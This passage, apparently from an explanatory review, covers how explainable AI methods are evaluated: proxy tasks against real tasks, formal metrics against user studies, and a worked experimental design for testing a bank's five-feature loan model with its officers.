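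Doshi-Velez and Kim say that researchers can test interpretability without human participants mainly when earlier experiments have validated the type of model or the proxy. For example, if experiments have shown that people can use short decision trees, a researcher who finds a better way to build short trees only has to show that the new trees are more accurate. They also accept formal proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

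Such permission covers only what the earlier experiments tested. Even if crowdworkers can follow a tree with eight questions, the bank doesn't know whether its officers can find mistakes in a tree with thirty. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table of results, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, and using statistics to find which tasks have similar needs. Researchers could then predict which methods would suit a new task, but they would need an experiment on a real task to fill each cell.

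### Do cheaper tests predict performance on the real task?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the real one. The real task was to look at a plate of food and judge whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice on 24 plates and was wrong on a quarter of them. It explained its advice either with photographs of four similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

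In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
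| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who judged the food caught many more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw lists of ingredients, although most of them preferred and trusted the lists. A developer judging by accuracy on the prediction task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. People doing the prediction task happened to prefer the similar plates, the opposite of what people preferred in the real task.

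Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas people judging food can ignore it. A smaller study supports this. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Speaking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

Formal proxies have also predicted people's performance poorly. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. One of the proxies was the sparsity of an explanation, measured by

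$$\frac{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}{\lVert\phi\rVert_2}$$

where $\phi$ is the list of contributions. For Dana's contributions of −4, −5 and −22.5, this gives 31.5 / 23.4 ≈ 1.35. The ratio would be 1 if a single feature accounted for everything and about 1.73 if all three contributed equally.

Neither sparsity nor faithfulness reliably predicted how clear people found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions. None of the eight versions made people more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations made them more confident. This is strong evidence against choosing explanations by these scores, at least for similar work. It is weaker evidence about choosing small models, because the researchers varied the explanations and not the number of features in the model.

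A formal proxy may still detect large differences. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Raising the correctness of explanations from 85% to 95% may therefore not help people predict an AI's decisions.

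*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak links between automated scores and people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision. Combining several scores did not reliably strengthen these links. But Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that ratings predict performance poorly, so a score could be useful even if it doesn't match them.

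### A test of the bank's five-feature model

Suppose the bank says that its new five-feature model helps loan officers catch errors. This claim could be tested with an experiment modeled on one in fraud detection. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated a study by Jesus and colleagues in which three professional analysts reviewed online purchases. Jesus and colleagues had used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, measured accuracy, and attributed an improvement to the explanations.

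Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real share of fraud, 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through mistakes:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{wrongly blocked}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{missed fraud}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of a purchase, $\beta$ is the chance of losing a sale by blocking it, and $\delta$ is the chance of losing the customer's future business, which is worth $\lambda$ times the purchase. Missing a fraud costs $\alpha$ times its value. With the invented values $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, wrongly blocking a $100 purchase costs $80 and missing a $100 fraud costs $150. If the measure were accuracy, each would count as one mistake, no worse than a mistake about a $5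 purchase. After these changes, the researchers found no evidence that explanations added anything to the model's score.

The bank could divide its officers at random into five groups. Everyone sees the same application files.

| Group | What officers see besides the file | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing | Shows whether the model helps at all |
| Decision only | The model's decision | The no-explanation control |
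| Five features | The decision and the five weights | Tests the bank's claim |
| Sham | The decision and a chart made for another applicant | Shows whether any chart would help as much |
| Twenty features | The decision and the weights of a 20-feature model | Shows whether having few features matters |

As in the apartment experiments, the researchers would use only cases where the smaller and larger models agree. Amarasinghe and colleagues used similar controls, including random and irrelevant explanations.

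The researchers could not tell from past loans alone which decisions were errors, because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and some approved borrowers default through bad luck that no officer could have foreseen. They therefore plant errors that a careful reader of the file could find. In one application, the income has an extra zero, but a payslip shows the true figure. In another, the model counts two payments as overdue, but a letter shows that the bank had lost them. Each officer reviews 80 applications, 12 of which contain an error that makes the model's decision wrong. The number is small because officers would soon learn to distrust every decision if half of the applications contained errors.

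An officer who overturned every decision would catch all the errors, so the outcome measure must also count needless reversals. Suppose a missed error costs the bank $2,000 and a needless reversal costs $300. Officers who see only the decision catch 40% of the errors and overturn 5% of the 68 correct decisions. On average, each officer misses 7.2 errors and makes 3.4 needless reversals, which costs the bank 7.2 × $2,000 + 3.4 × $300 = $15,420.

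If officers who see the five weights catch 50% of the errors without overturning more correct decisions, the bank's cost falls to $13,020. But if the weights also lead them to overturn 20% of the correct decisions, the cost rises to $16,080, even though they catch more errors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, each group must judge about this many planted errors:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2}\approx 384$$

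This assumes that all judgements are independent, but careful officers will tend to catch more errors than careless ones. If two judgements by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements must be 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as large, which means about 68 officers in each group, or 340 in all.

Ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Buçinca and colleagues report that people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with advice alone (p = 0.02). The published statistics imply that they treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, so the evidence for this gain is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem.

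The bank should state in advance what result would refute its claim. Suppose it claims that the five weights raise the share of errors caught by at least 10 percentage points. With 68 officers per group, the margin of error is about 7 points. An observed gain of 2 points over the decision-only group would put the true gain between −5 and 9 points, which would refute the claim because the whole range is below 10. An observed gain of 6 points would be inconclusive because its range, −1 to 13, includes 10.

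A large gain would not support the whole claim if other groups improved just as much. If the sham chart helped equally, officers probably benefited from having to look again, not from the model's weights. If the 20-feature model helped equally, its explanation was useful, but not because of a small number of features.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin and Semenova, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

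| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of its objective | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70% to 96%. It also includes only about one answer for each of the 20 different questions, so it can't show how accurate the 11% figures are. If the language model had wrongly found user studies in even 5% of the papers that had none, nearly half of the user studies it reported would not exist.

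*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower figure. Of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation involving people, and 128 (0.7%) had run a study. This figure may be too low, because the search can miss studies that use other terms. Many of the papers may also make no claim that needs a study. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey did not cover that field's conferences.

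Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used post hoc explanation methods, most of them at universities. Only 12% had run a user study to check their explanations, while 44% had compared them with expert knowledge and 35% had used a quantitative metric. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 76% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, which may be true, although many of them had no good way of knowing.

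The researchers propose a checklist for papers on explainability:

- Does the paper define its objective precisely?
- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the objective?
- Does it describe a concrete use?
- Does it test the explanation in its intended setting, with people?

If the last test isn't possible, they would accept an automated metric that earlier experiments have shown to predict people's performance on the task. For example, the bank could test its officers on a few models with different numbers of features. If the officers reliably caught more errors with fewer features, the bank could use the number of features to compare similar models for the same task.

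### What user studies cost and where they mislead

Reliable tests with experts are rare partly because they need so many participants. Few banks could spare 340 loan officers, and researchers may also need permission from an ethics board. Many expert studies are therefore tiny. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows several explanations of one model side by side, and describes its evaluation as closest to the application-grounded level. The three specialists who took part found the tool useful, but three opinions can't show how often it would improve a decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 500 decisions for each condition, but they recruited the same three analysts as the earlier study, so their result may not apply to analysts elsewhere.

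A large study can also become out of date. If the bank retrains its model every month, officers may see different weights from the ones the researchers tested. Officers also gain experience, and those who know that some applications contain planted errors may read the files more carefully than usual.

Simulating users with language models is cheaper than testing people. *ConSim* (2025) cites evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to agree with those from people, but it offers simulation as an approximation and a reason to run human studies, not as a replacement. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concludes that the simulated users are unreliable substitutes. That study tested AI agents that carry out users' requests, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

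### Do formal properties need user studies?

Barbiero and colleagues would use user studies only to choose the assumptions about the user and the way to present a model. They consider everything else a formal property that researchers should check by proof or calculation.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) rejects the idea that every paper on explainable AI needs a user study. Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person, and they think only the second requires experiments. Without a theory of what counts as an explanation, researchers would have an unlimited number of candidates to test.

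Some requirements also follow from an explanation's purpose and can be identified without an experiment. If Dana asks how she could get a loan next year, the bank should not suggest changing her age, because she can't. But if she suspects discrimination, an explanation that leaves out her age could hide evidence of it.

Barbiero and colleagues list three kinds of claim that a test could refute, which the bank's model can illustrate:

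| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Postcode never affects the decision | A calculation showing that it does |
| Empirical | No five-feature linear model can have an error below 15% | A five-feature linear model with a lower error |
| Epistemic (about what people can know) | Officers can predict the model's decisions on new applications | Officers who try and fail |

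This division works well for the claim about postcodes, which a computer can check faster and more reliably than a user study could.

Proof works less well for the claim that a model is interpretable to loan officers. If the bank wrongly assumes that its officers can follow any model that adds up five features, a proof that the model has this form is no evidence that they understand it.

The bank could test this assumption by building ten models that break Barbiero and colleagues' constraints to different degrees and measuring how well officers predict each one. If officers did better with models that came closer to meeting the constraints, the bank could rely on calculation for similar models. If not, the constraints would describe a user unlike the officers. The poor record of sparsity and faithfulness scores is a reason to run this test, but it doesn't refute Barbiero and colleagues, because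 those scores were not derived from a description of the people in the experiments.

Freiesleben and König say that a purely formal evaluation can be enough if people have already tested that type of explanation, which is almost the same condition that Doshi-Velez and Kim set. They also accept formal tests when a method's purpose is to estimate a quantity, since researchers can then measure its speed and accuracy. The two sides still disagree about how far one experiment's results extend to new models and users.

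### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about what happens inside a model should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. They should also be reproducible across repeated runs and new kinds of input, and predictive, so that researchers can use them to anticipate failures.

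Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these people could stand for "doctor" or for "man". Both interpretations fit the data perfectly but make different predictions about a female doctor. If the neuron is active for her and makes the model choose the masculine form, the model is inferring sex from profession.

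Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standard:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three requirements. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from earlier work, not the results of a shared experiment. A family's rating also may not apply to every claim made with it. For example, Gao and colleagues' explanation of how their model closes brackets correctly predicted a failure on long lists.

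An interpretation could meet the whole standard and still be too complicated to use, because the requirements concern the model and not the reader. The requirements are most useful as a check before a user study. The bank could verify by computer that an explanation describes its model correctly on new applications before asking 340 officers to use it in a study.
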